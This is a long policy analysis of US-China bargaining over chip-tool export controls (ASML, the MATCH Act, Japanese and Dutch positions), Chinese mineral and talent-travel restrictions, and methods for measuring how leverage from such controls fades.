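ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and by far the largest maker of immersion DUV machines. Nikon of Japan is the only other established supplier of immersion machines, so a Dutch ban without a Japanese one would send the affected customers to Nikon. Canon, also Japanese, sells older, non-immersion machines. Chinese firms meet only about 1 per cent of their country's lithography needs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

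### How the Dutch and Japanese controls grew

Washington obtained the strictest control in this field by persuading the Dutch government, which licensed an EUV machine for a Chinese customer in 2018, let the licence lapse the next year after American lobbying, and has not granted another. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

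Controls on immersion DUV machines took longer. In June 2023 the Dutch government issued rules, effective that September, requiring export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion models. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of two older models to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government began requiring its own licences for those two models in September 2024, so ASML now applies to The Hague for them. Japan has controlled 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, by TrendForce's count, and in 2024 it added certain electron microscopes and the technology for a new type of transistor.

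When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with comparable controls. Allies could therefore avoid the US rule by adopting their own.

China still buys a large amount of foreign chipmaking equipment despite these controls. It spent $38 billion on imported equipment in 2024, or 39 per cent of the main suppliers' worldwide revenue, according to a House committee report cited in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*.

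### Keeping the machines running

Washington and its allies now disagree most about servicing machines that Chinese factories already own. American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced factories. ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, may still do so, even if they could no longer sell the machine there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Both companies keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate tools, replace parts and do preventive maintenance.

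Chinese chipmakers have prepared for a sales ban, so a servicing ban could hurt them more. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. It expects the share of usable chips to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stops servicing the machines. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would be inoperable within a year, but ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers who service them in China are Chinese and would stay when their employers left. Parts would be harder to replace. Immersion machines regularly need new laser light sources, which come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, and it is unclear how well a Chinese supplier such as Beijing RSLaser could fill in.

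ChinaTalk's doubts are convincing for routine maintenance and for etching tools, where Chinese machines are close to the frontier. The doubts are much less convincing for lithography, because a factory that permanently lost an ASML machine would have no domestic replacement.

### The MATCH Act

The second Trump administration has been reluctant to tighten controls on chipmaking tools, so in April 2026 members of Congress from both parties proposed doing it by law, through the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would ban the most important tools from all of China, cut off listed Chinese chipmakers more completely, and give allies a deadline to do the same. If allies missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on their equipment, on the legal basis that it contains American software, technology or parts. Existing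 foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

The first House version, dated 2 April, alarmed the industry. By mid-April its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, had a narrower substitute, described in Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026). He dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep holes for memory chips, but kept the ban on immersion DUV tools. The Senate sponsors introduced a harsher text on 13 April.

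| Provision | Senate bill as introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, plus one extension of up to 60 |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC, YMTC | CXMT, SMIC, YMTC |
| Immersion DUV | All machines, countrywide | Countrywide, by technical specification |
| Cryogenic etch tools | Countrywide ban | No blanket ban |
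| Servicing in listed factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no policy of denial in the main clause |
| Expiry | None | Five years |

The House and Senate versions differ in substance, although ChinaTalk calls them identical. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an ally that obtained the full extension would have 240 days, which is the starting deadline in the House version.

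The softening on servicing is also less certain than Reuters suggests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) omits the policy of denial from the clause that imposes the licence. But it requires officials to certify every year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard" as exports, which face a presumption of denial. A strict administration could therefore interpret the text as restoring the ban. The amendment's definition of servicing is also broad enough to cover remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance practice.

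The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. In July senators put a stronger version, along with two bills on AI chips, into an amendment to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). If these are the same three bills as in July, they include the MATCH Act. Leaders expected to release the text within days. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether allies would face the Senate's terms or the House's.

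### The sponsors' case and the Dutch reply

The MATCH Act's sponsors object that Chinese firms can get round controls on named companies by buying through fronts and subsidiaries, and that allied companies can sell and service what American ones may not. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) says that the present arrangement "puts American companies last". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted there, accuses foreign suppliers of free riding while the United States bears the cost of controls. On security, the sponsors argue, correctly, that a tool ban works only if every supplier joins, because American restrictions on etching tools achieve little if Tokyo Electron fills the order.

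Recent history also gives them some support, because Washington has been pressing The Hague and Tokyo since at least 2022 and the servicing gap is still open. The Senate bill describes a negotiated agreement as the best route and mentions "positive incentives" for allies, but neither version specifies those incentives or provides money for them.

The Dutch government objects less to the aim of the American controls than to Washington imposing them. Its foreign ministry told POLITICO that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc reports. In Washington in June, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that the Netherlands shared American worries about military users but did not want "cooperation by force", according to van Gerven (2026), in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. On the same trip he formally brought his country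 into Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI and chip supply chains, so the dispute has not ended cooperation. The Dutch government would rather judge licences case by case, and members of parliament have backed it. Some of them want protective measures at European level, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

ASML has a lot of revenue at stake in China, though estimates differ. China's share of ASML's revenue in 2025 was 33 per cent according to IO+ and 27 per cent according to CSIS, perhaps because IO+ counts only machines. ASML expects the share to be about 20 per cent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, or close to €5 billion on 2025 figures. His estimate probably includes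 lost machine sales, since €5 billion seems too much for servicing alone when ASML earned only about €8 billion from servicing and upgrades worldwide that year.

Dassen also argues that a ban would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, and Beijing was already pushing for self-sufficiency. According to CSIS, it has required factories to buy at least half their equipment domestically since December 2025. A ban might speed up this push, which would continue even if the ban were later lifted.

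CSIS argues that a ban that crippled the Chinese memory chip makers CXMT and YMTC would also raise memory prices for everyone, including American AI companies. Memory chips are already scarce because of AI data centres, and their prices rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

The strongest Dutch argument is that American policy is inconsistent. Washington licenses Nvidia's H200 chips for China while asking the Netherlands to give up sales of machines whose basic design is two decades old. The sponsors can reply that they oppose the H200 sales too, and that the same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict them. But a Dutch minister has to deal with the whole American government, including the part that collects revenue from those sales.

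### Beijing's answers fall on the allies

Beijing can also restrict what these companies export. ASML's machines contain rare-earth magnets, so China's October 2025 rules could have required a Chinese licence for a Dutch machine bound for Taiwan or Arizona. A single machine might then have needed Dutch approval because of its destination, US approval because of its American parts and Chinese approval because of its magnets. Those rules are now suspended, but the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers depend on a truce that their governments did not negotiate and cannot extend.

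The Nexperia dispute shows how this can go wrong. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that carmakers use by the hundred in every vehicle. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 also applied to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 emergency law to take a veto over the company's decisions, and a court soon suspended its Chinese chief executive. The minister blamed poor governance, but court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would almost certainly have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption. CSIS attributes the Dutch move partly to American pressure over the rule.

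On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. Those plants package most of the chips it makes in Europe, and carmakers on several continents ran short within weeks. Honda had to stop production in Mexico. Beijing agreed in Busan to let shipments resume, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. The Netherlands had suffered retaliation for a step it took partly to satisfy an American rule, which Washington then set aside in a deal with Beijing. Dutch officials will remember this if they are asked to tighten limits on servicing lithography machines.

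Japan's case began outside the chip dispute. On 6 January 2026 MOFCOM banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users and to anyone else whose use would strengthen Japan's military, and threatened legal action against people in other countries who passed such goods on. It cited Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's suggestion in November that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. The ministry said that civilian trade would not suffer, but within days press reports said that Chinese exporters had also reduced shipments of heavy rare earths and magnets to ordinary Japanese manufacturers. In February the ministry listed 20 Japanese organisations.

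Beijing is already restricting Chinese materials that Japan's toolmakers need. It imposed the restriction over Taiwan, not lithography, but this still affects any American request to Tokyo, because an American offer to settle the chip dispute would not remove the restriction. In 2024, according to press reports, Toyota had warned Japanese officials that Beijing might cut off critical minerals if Japan tightened its chip-tool controls further.

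China added to the pressure in April 2026 with supply-chain security regulations that, as CSIS explains, combined its scattered trade powers into one framework. It also has blocking rules against compliance with foreign sanctions, so ASML might face claims in Chinese courts if it obeyed an American servicing ban.

### What an ally can block, and its price

The foreign direct product rule may let Washington stop ASML and Japanese toolmakers from selling lithography machines to China, but no American rule can make the Dutch or Japanese government issue an export licence. So if American negotiators offered Beijing immersion machines or guaranteed servicing in return for a ceiling on AI training, they would be promising something that another government would have to deliver.

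The Dutch would probably be glad to allow more trade, but it would be harder to restore the control if China broke the ceiling and Washington wanted it back. Machines already delivered would stay in China, and the Dutch government would have to reimpose the ban, lose the sales a second time and face any retaliation. Servicing is therefore a better thing to offer than machines, because ASML can withdraw its engineers in days. But even a servicing snapback would need an advance Dutch commitment that would survive a change of cabinet.

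An ally can also refuse to tighten controls. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk thinks the comparison has limits because Europeans saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, whereas a tool ban hurts particular companies. That is fair, but the Nexperia affair stopped car factories, so chip restrictions can also do wider damage. CSIS goes too far when it says that the Netherlands and Japan cannot control items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-member regime for dual-use goods. Both did so in 2023, so they are able to act alone but lack a reason to.

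The MATCH Act would make the allies' position in a bargain even more awkward. Under both versions, an ally that adopted matching controls could win release from the American ones, but if it later "materially weakened" its own, Commerce would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days of the agencies' finding. If an American president asked the Dutch government to resume servicing as part of an AI agreement, it would risk having those controls reimposed for complying, unless the agencies chose not to make that finding or Congress changed the law.

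The terms for an ally's help therefore depend on whether controls are being tightened or loosened. To tighten them, the Dutch and Japanese would need protection against Chinese retaliation and some compensation for lost sales, and Washington would find both easier to ask for if it were not selling H200s. China has already granted one form of protection, general licences for American users of rare earths and their suppliers, and American negotiators could ask Beijing to extend these to Dutch and Japanese toolmakers on the same terms. To loosen controls, the allies would want a written assurance that Washington will not punish their companies for the trade it has just approved, and notice before any reversal.

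In either case they would have to agree before Washington and Beijing announced anything. Consulting them at that stage takes time and risks leaks, and BIS is badly placed to do it. CSIS reports that the agency has lost many of its experienced negotiators and limited staff contact with foreign governments. Washington could instead leave lithography out and bargain only with controls it can lift by itself, such as those on American chips. That would be quicker, but ASML's machines are probably worth more to Beijing over the long run, because SMIC can use them to make replacements for chips that China cannot buy.

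## Talent: limits on who may work and travel

Chip factories need engineers as well as machines, and in October 2022 Washington restricted both within a week. Beijing has since begun to control where its own AI researchers may travel. Each government could lift its limits on people without asking an ally. In practice, though, these limits are harder to trade in negotiations than limits on Dutch lithography machines, because nobody can take back knowledge once it has moved, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a government has lifted a travel limit.

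### Washington's limits

The October 2022 chip rule's limits on people took effect on 12 October, five days after the main chip controls. They apply to "US persons", which Mezha.Media lists as American citizens, permanent residents, people living in the United States and American companies. BIS required them to get a licence before shipping an item to China, helping someone else ship it, or servicing it there, if that would help a factory develop or make advanced chips. The requirement covers even foreign items otherwise outside American export rules. *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (The China Project, 2022) gives the thresholds for advanced chips as 16 or 14 nanometres for logic chips, 128 layers for flash memory and an 18-nanometre half-pitch for working memory.

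BIS needed a legal argument for this. Congress had authorised it to control Americans' support for nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence, but the existing controls generally applied only to people who knew their work served such ends. BIS reasoned that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made this hard to know, so it required a licence whether or not the person knew. Officials would deny applications by default, except those for factories in China with American or allied owners. BIS expected this provision to add five applications a year, compared with 1,600 for advanced chips, presumably because it thought Americans would stop the work rather than ask permission.

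Many did stop, and some companies went further than the rule required. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, told its American employees to leave research projects immediately, and ASML told its US staff to stop all dealings with Chinese customers, according to Fortune (2022). Three American toolmakers withdrew staff from the memory maker YMTC the same week, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. YMTC's chief executive, who held a US passport, had stepped down just before the announcement, according to Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave*.

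Evertiq estimated that 16 listed Chinese chip companies employed 43 Americans at about chief-executive level. Cao reported in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that several such executives had worked in the American industry and become US citizens before returning to China. The rule did not force every American in Chinese semiconductors to resign, as The China Project pointed out, but few executives wanted to test what it allowed.

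Chinese engineers in the United States could mostly carry on working under the new controls, although American engineers at an advanced factory in Wuhan could not. When a company in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, American law treats this as an export to the employee's country, known as a deemed export. BIS exempted deemed exports from its new licence requirement for advanced chips. Under a related control on less powerful chips, it let foreign staff keep whatever access they already had.

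Visa policy has been less consistent. In December 2020 the State Department limited Chinese Communist Party members and their immediate families to one-month, single-entry visas; they could previously get ten-year visas. Hong Kong Free Press' *US tightens travel rules for Chinese Communist Party members* (2020) reports an estimate that the limit could in theory apply to 270 million people. In May 2025 Washington announced a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas. Two weeks later, Trump listed Chinese students' access to American universities among his concessions to Beijing in the June deal. This is a precedent for trading mobility, but Washington was only withdrawing a threat it had just made.

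### Beijing's limits, reported and published

Most of what outsiders know about Beijing's treatment of individual researchers comes from anonymous sources. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, the authorities feared that travellers would reveal confidential information or that Washington would detain them as a bargaining chip. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes these as warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, with no formal ban. The AI company DeepSeek restricted its employees' travel around the same time, but The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* could not establish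 whether the company or the government was behind the restriction.

The best-known case is Manus, a maker of AI agents that began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it in 2025 for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of its founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The account of the exit bans relies on three unnamed people, but Beijing's April decision against the purchase is public.

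In May, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported a wider restriction, again citing unnamed sources. It said founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad, whereas some had previously only had to report their trips. Officials were choosing people by their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. The industry ministry did not respond to questions. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* attributes to Bloomberg a claim that researchers were surrendering their passports, but Bloomberg's article mentions that practice only at state-owned enterprises and among party officials. In September, Bloomberg's sources added that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk,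 relaying the report, notes that it was unclear how many families this affected.

The published rules are narrower. On 17 April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, passed a regulation on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July, according to Freshfields' *PRC’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026). It forbids investors to use foreign investments to transfer technology whose export China bans or restricts. CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* explains that "transfer" includes sending technical staff abroad, arranging jobs for them there, and giving cross-border guidance or training. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that some investors had treated these activities as a legal grey area. A start-up that wanted to move its engineers to Singapore, as Manus did, would now have to check whether they would take any restricted technology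 with them.

A second regulation, in force since 15 September, allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that "may endanger" industrial or technological security (Article 4, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, Sinocism, 2026). A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times takes "may endanger" to mean that officials need not wait for any harm. Bans on the regulation's other grounds last from six months to three years, but Zhou (2026) notes in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that bans on this ground have no time limit. Officials must normally give written reasons, but may withhold them where national security is at stake.

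CISTEC thinks Article 4 supplies a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's chief executive. According to *841 号令深度解读*, a law firm's commentary (宋 and 管, 2026), the regulation creates no general approval requirement, so Article 4 does not supply a legal basis for the reported travel approvals. Those approvals must rest on some other authority, which Beijing has not publicly identified. There is also no evidence yet of how officials will use Article 4. TIMEWELL (2026) had found no implementing rules or reported cases by 6 November.

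### A reply to Washington, or a policy of its own?

One reason to see Beijing's limits as retaliation is that they resemble Washington's. Both governments now control what their own nationals may do with sensitive knowledge, and Beijing's ban on guidance, training and postings abroad is similar to the American ban on "support". Beijing also had a grievance over Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's Meng Wanzhou at Washington's request. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* cites her case to explain the fear of detention. American chip controls have probably made Chinese engineers more valuable as well, because a country short of chips depends more on people who can do without them.

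The four tests applied earlier to chips and minerals mostly suggest that Beijing's travel limits were meant to protect know-how, not to answer the US-persons rule. The travel warnings came more than two years after that rule, so their timing is no evidence of a reply. They came less than six weeks after DeepSeek released R1, which showed how much valuable knowledge Chinese laboratories had to guard. The two measures are also less alike in design than they look. An American engineer may travel freely to Shanghai provided she does not help with restricted equipment, whereas Beijing's approvals control the travel itself.

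Beijing has not presented these measures as a response to any American rule. Officials said the exit and entry regulation was meant to protect Chinese travellers, manage foreigners' entry and supervise visa agents. The anonymous sources cited leaks, and told Bloomberg that the approvals were not necessarily linked to Manus.

Most of these measures would probably have come anyway. Beijing has restricted travel by nuclear scientists and state-company executives for years. Officials spent more than a year drafting the outbound investment regulation and had put it on the State Council's 2025 agenda, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, so the work began before Meta bought Manus. China has meanwhile made entry easier, extending visa-free travel to citizens of 50 countries by February 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Expands Cross-Border Policies to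 Boost Exchange of Talents and International Travel* (2025). The government is letting foreigners in more freely while watching its own experts more closely because it is trying to keep knowledge at home.

Some of Beijing's limits on people are openly retaliatory, but these are aimed at foreign companies. The Jerusalem Post reports that the supply-chain decrees of April 2026 allow exit bans on employees of foreign firms that help enforce sanctions against China. Article 5 of the exit and entry regulation also provides for refusing entry to foreigners on China's countermeasures lists. Beijing might suspend these powers if Washington suspended the sanctions behind them. Repealing any single American measure is unlikely to end the approval requirements for AI staff, although a credible American promise not to detain Chinese researchers would remove one of the reported reasons for them.

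### Why people make poor bargaining chips

Suppose Beijing dropped its approval requirement in return for chip licences, and Washington later stopped the chips. Beijing could restore the requirement at once, but researchers who had already moved to California would still be there, with everything they knew. The effect of the American rule is easier to restore, as companies showed in 2022 when they pulled their engineers out of Chinese factories within a week. But after a year of American help, a factory's staff would keep what they had learned.

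Travel limits also affect individual rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has only signed, protects everyone's right to leave any country, with exceptions for national security that must be set out in law. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) notes that Article 4 lets provincial governments bar a person from leaving over conduct abroad that diplomats have reported.

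If Washington made concessions to free such people, Beijing would have a reason to hold more of them. China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, nine days after Meng's arrest, and freed them in September 2021, when she was able to go home. The exchange worked, but the two men had spent nearly three years in prison.

Washington also has no matching rule to suspend, unlike at Busan. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* calls it "unthinkable" that Western governments would restrict private researchers as China has.

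The most practical difficulty with travel limits is measuring them. Beijing could suspend its October 2025 notices because it had published them, but it cannot formally suspend travel approvals that it has never acknowledged. Absences are also hard to interpret, because a researcher who misses a conference in California may have lacked permission, lacked a visa or chosen not to go.

| Limit | How outsiders know of it | What they could see if it ended |
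|---|---|---|
| US-persons rule | Published rule | A published amendment |
| Chinese outbound investment rules on staff | Published regulation | A published amendment |
| Chinese exit bans for technology breaches | Published regulation | An amendment, but not the end of individual bans |
| Exit bans on Manus's founders | Unnamed sources | The two men travelling abroad |
| Travel approvals for AI staff and families | Unnamed sources | Almost nothing |

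### What the two sides could exchange

Negotiators can avoid much of this by asking for permission for named people to make particular kinds of trip, without trying to change the general policy. Safety researchers, who test models for dangerous abilities and study how to prevent accidents, are the obvious group to start with. If the AI dialogue that the two governments discussed in September 2026 goes ahead, these researchers could travel to its meetings.

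Beijing could grant standing approval to travel to everyone on an agreed list. Washington could issue multiple-entry visas, including to Communist Party members, and both could promise in writing not to detain the other's researchers. Each side could then count the applications, the days officials took to answer and the trips people made, which would reveal a broken promise within weeks.

Beijing will probably object, fairly, that a researcher who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities usually knows a good deal about how to build one. It might offer a short list of researchers or insist on meeting in China, which would fit its easier entry rules and be a reasonable start. Beijing also has reasons to be flexible. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* argues that the curbs may push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers. Damien Ma of Carnegie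 China, quoted in Nusca (2026), *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, thinks that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

Any AI limit that depends on visits to data centres fails if the inspectors cannot travel. Existing rules on both sides would obstruct them. Beijing could refuse entry to an American inspector whose name was on a countermeasures list, and a Chinese AI expert might need approval to leave for an inspection in Texas. Anything the Chinese expert learned there about controlled technology could count as a deemed export. An American who installed monitoring equipment in a Chinese chip factory would want written clearance under the US-persons rule, given how nervously companies reacted to that rule in 2022.

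Washington and Moscow dealt with similar problems in their nuclear treaties by exchanging lists of inspectors in advance and granting them visas and legal immunities. An AI agreement could do the same, with a standing American licence and a standing Chinese exit approval. Negotiators should keep these permissions out of any snapback clause. If a dispute over chips automatically cancelled the inspectors' visas, each government would be unable to inspect the other's data centres when it had most reason to do so.

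## Measuring leverage and how fast it fades

Negotiators need to know how much harm ending a control would spare the other side, and how much of that harm will disappear anyway while they talk. This is easier to estimate for minerals and chips than for travel approvals, because trade in goods produces customs records and market prices, and satellites can photograph the buildings involved.

### Four estimates and an example

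The most direct measure of a control's harm to its target is the premium buyers pay to get round it. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, lists one broker who resold $180 million worth of Nvidia chips in China for $230 million and another who got $103 million for chips worth about $50 million. Those premiums of 28 and 106 per cent probably understate the harm, since they leave out buyers who found no smuggler. A falling premium can mean that buyers have found a substitute, or only that smuggling has become easier.

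Export controls also hurt the side that imposes them. In the March 2026 CSIS survey, 54 per cent of chip and information technology companies said they had lost business because of slow export licensing. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, estimated that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value after export controls hit their Chinese customers. These losses can last longer than the target's, because a customer who has found another supplier may never come back.

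The next thing to measure is how long the target takes to find a substitute. The target needs the substitute in quantity, at an acceptable price and quality, not just a working prototype. Substitution usually happens gradually, so negotiators can express its speed as the share of the harm that disappears each year.

Third parties' losses matter because allied governments may refuse to help with a control that hurts their own firms, and those firms will help pay for substitutes. According to CSIS, shipments of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 per cent, and of rare earths by 78 per cent, in the first two months after Beijing restricted dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026. Japan processes Chinese rare earths for American defence, car and chip companies, so the shortage could spread to them.

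A hypothetical example shows how the estimates combine. Suppose a control causes its target 100 units of harm in the first year, and substitution cuts the yearly harm by 30 per cent each year. The yearly harm runs 100, 70, 49 and so on, for a total of 100 / 0.3, or about 333. After two years, the harm still to come is 49 / 0.3, or about 163. Waiting two years has therefore roughly halved the most the target would give up to have the control lifted.

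| Years since the control began (illustrative) | Harm to the target that year | Harm still to come | Cost to the imposing side that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 333 | 20 |
| 1 | 70 | 233 | 20 |
| 2 | 49 | 163 | 20 |
| 3 | 34 | 114 | 20 |
| 4 | 24 | 80 | 20 |

If the imposing side's own cost stays at 20 a year, the control hurts both sides equally after about four and a half years.

These totals apply when the controls are lifted permanently and the target trusts that they will stay lifted. A one-year suspension, like those the two governments exchanged at Busan, spares the target only that year's harm, which is 100 if the suspension is granted at the start and 49 if it is granted two years later. Substitution can also continue during a suspension, as it did with chip-design software in 2025.

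The total can halve without a smooth decline. If a new mine took four years to open and then ended the harm completely, the total would fall from 400 to 200 in the first two years. But this result requires the target's needs to stay the same. If they grew by 43 per cent a year, the yearly harm would not fall, because 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1.

### Minerals and the lesson of 2010

China dominates other minerals besides gallium and graphite. It supplies more than half of American demand for 24 critical minerals, and over 90 per cent for rare earths, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025). These shares indicate how hard a sudden cut-off would hit, but not how long the harm would last. Carnegie expects gallium to be difficult to replace, while Canada and the United States could produce more germanium, and the Pentagon is already supporting such projects.

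In February 2025, two months after China's minerals ban, Carnegie found its immediate effects modest. Prices had spiked, but Beijing's introduction of licences in 2023 had given American buyers more than a year's warning, which they used to stockpile. Traders were also probably routing Chinese metal through third countries.

The rare-earth licensing rules of April 2025 did much more damage. In May China's exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and the European price of dysprosium roughly tripled within weeks. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. The American concessions of June and July are the best evidence of how much leverage this gave China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the resumption of Nvidia sales to the return of Chinese mineral shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei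 Ascend Production Ramp*.

China had used rare earths this way before. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands, and Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped. Beijing never announced an embargo, and some scholars doubt it ordered one. Japan freed the captain within days of the first press reports but kept its claim to the islands. RUSI's *Japan's Responses to China's Supply Chain Dominance* puts the ban at two months.

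The effect of China's rare earth restrictions faded because buyers and sellers found ways round them. Gholz, in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, credits new supply, the difficulty of administering the restrictions and quick adjustments in the market. He concludes that dependence on imported rare earths is less dangerous than many feared. Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*, a newsletter article with a free-market outlook, reports that exporters shipped lightly processed alloys that the quotas did not cover, refineries switched catalysts, and magnet makers used less rare earth in each magnet. Smugglers also took an estimated 15 to 30 per cent of production, or up to half according to the NZ Herald. Prices peaked in 2011 and soon returned to their earlier level.

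*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) uses patents and trade data to measure how companies responded to China's restrictions on rare earths. It finds that rare earths are complements to other inputs, so a factory cannot easily replace them with more of something else. Companies outside China instead invented ways to get more out of the rare earths they had. After the restrictions, innovation and exports rose abroad in the industries that rely on rare earths most. Developing these methods takes research, so they do little for a factory that runs out of magnets next month.

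How fast China's leverage faded depends on the measure. Its share of world output fell from over 90 per cent to about 70 per cent by 2014, according to Human Progress, a decline of roughly 6 per cent a year. Measured by price, the pressure was gone within a few years.

Low prices then undid some of the substitution. Molycorp, which had revived the Mountain Pass mine, went bankrupt in 2015. A government that controls a chokepoint can rebuild its leverage by relaxing the control, because cheap supplies drive new competitors out. Milo McBride of Carnegie told the NZ Herald that American policymakers had done "very little" about the dependence for 15 years. In July 2025 the Pentagon tried to prevent a repeat of Molycorp's failure by guaranteeing a minimum price to MP Materials, which now runs the mine. Without such support, a bargain that made Chinese rare earths plentiful again would make the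 next cut-off do more damage.

Beijing also learned from 2010. The NZ Herald reports that weeks after the embargo ended, government forces seized the mines near Longnan in Jiangxi province, which supplied much of the world's heavy rare earths and where organised crime had run much of the trade. Smugglers could therefore do less to relieve the shortage in 2025. Japan's state-backed minerals agency, Jogmec, turned to rare earths only after the 2010 crisis, according to Quartz, and helped finance the Australian producer Lynas. Japan's vulnerability in 2026 shows that a country can remain heavily dependent after 15 years of trying to reduce its dependence, especially on heavy rare earths.

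### How much computing power China has

Analysts compare AI chips in H100-equivalents, which count each chip as a fraction or multiple of one Nvidia H100. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and would have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post. American-designed chips would provide about 65 per cent of the 2027 total. Compute rented abroad would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million, or "nearly a third" of China's compute, as The Straits Times reported.

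Other estimates are lower but older. One analyst in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at about 2.8 million by estimating the computing demand of Chinese AI companies. A colleague had published an estimate of 2.7 million the day before, based on chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling reports and foreign cloud access. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first analyst admitted that the demand estimate involved a good deal of guesswork.

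Outsiders know least about the sources of compute that Washington is now trying to cut off. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The top figure is roughly all the compute on American-designed chips that was for rent worldwide.

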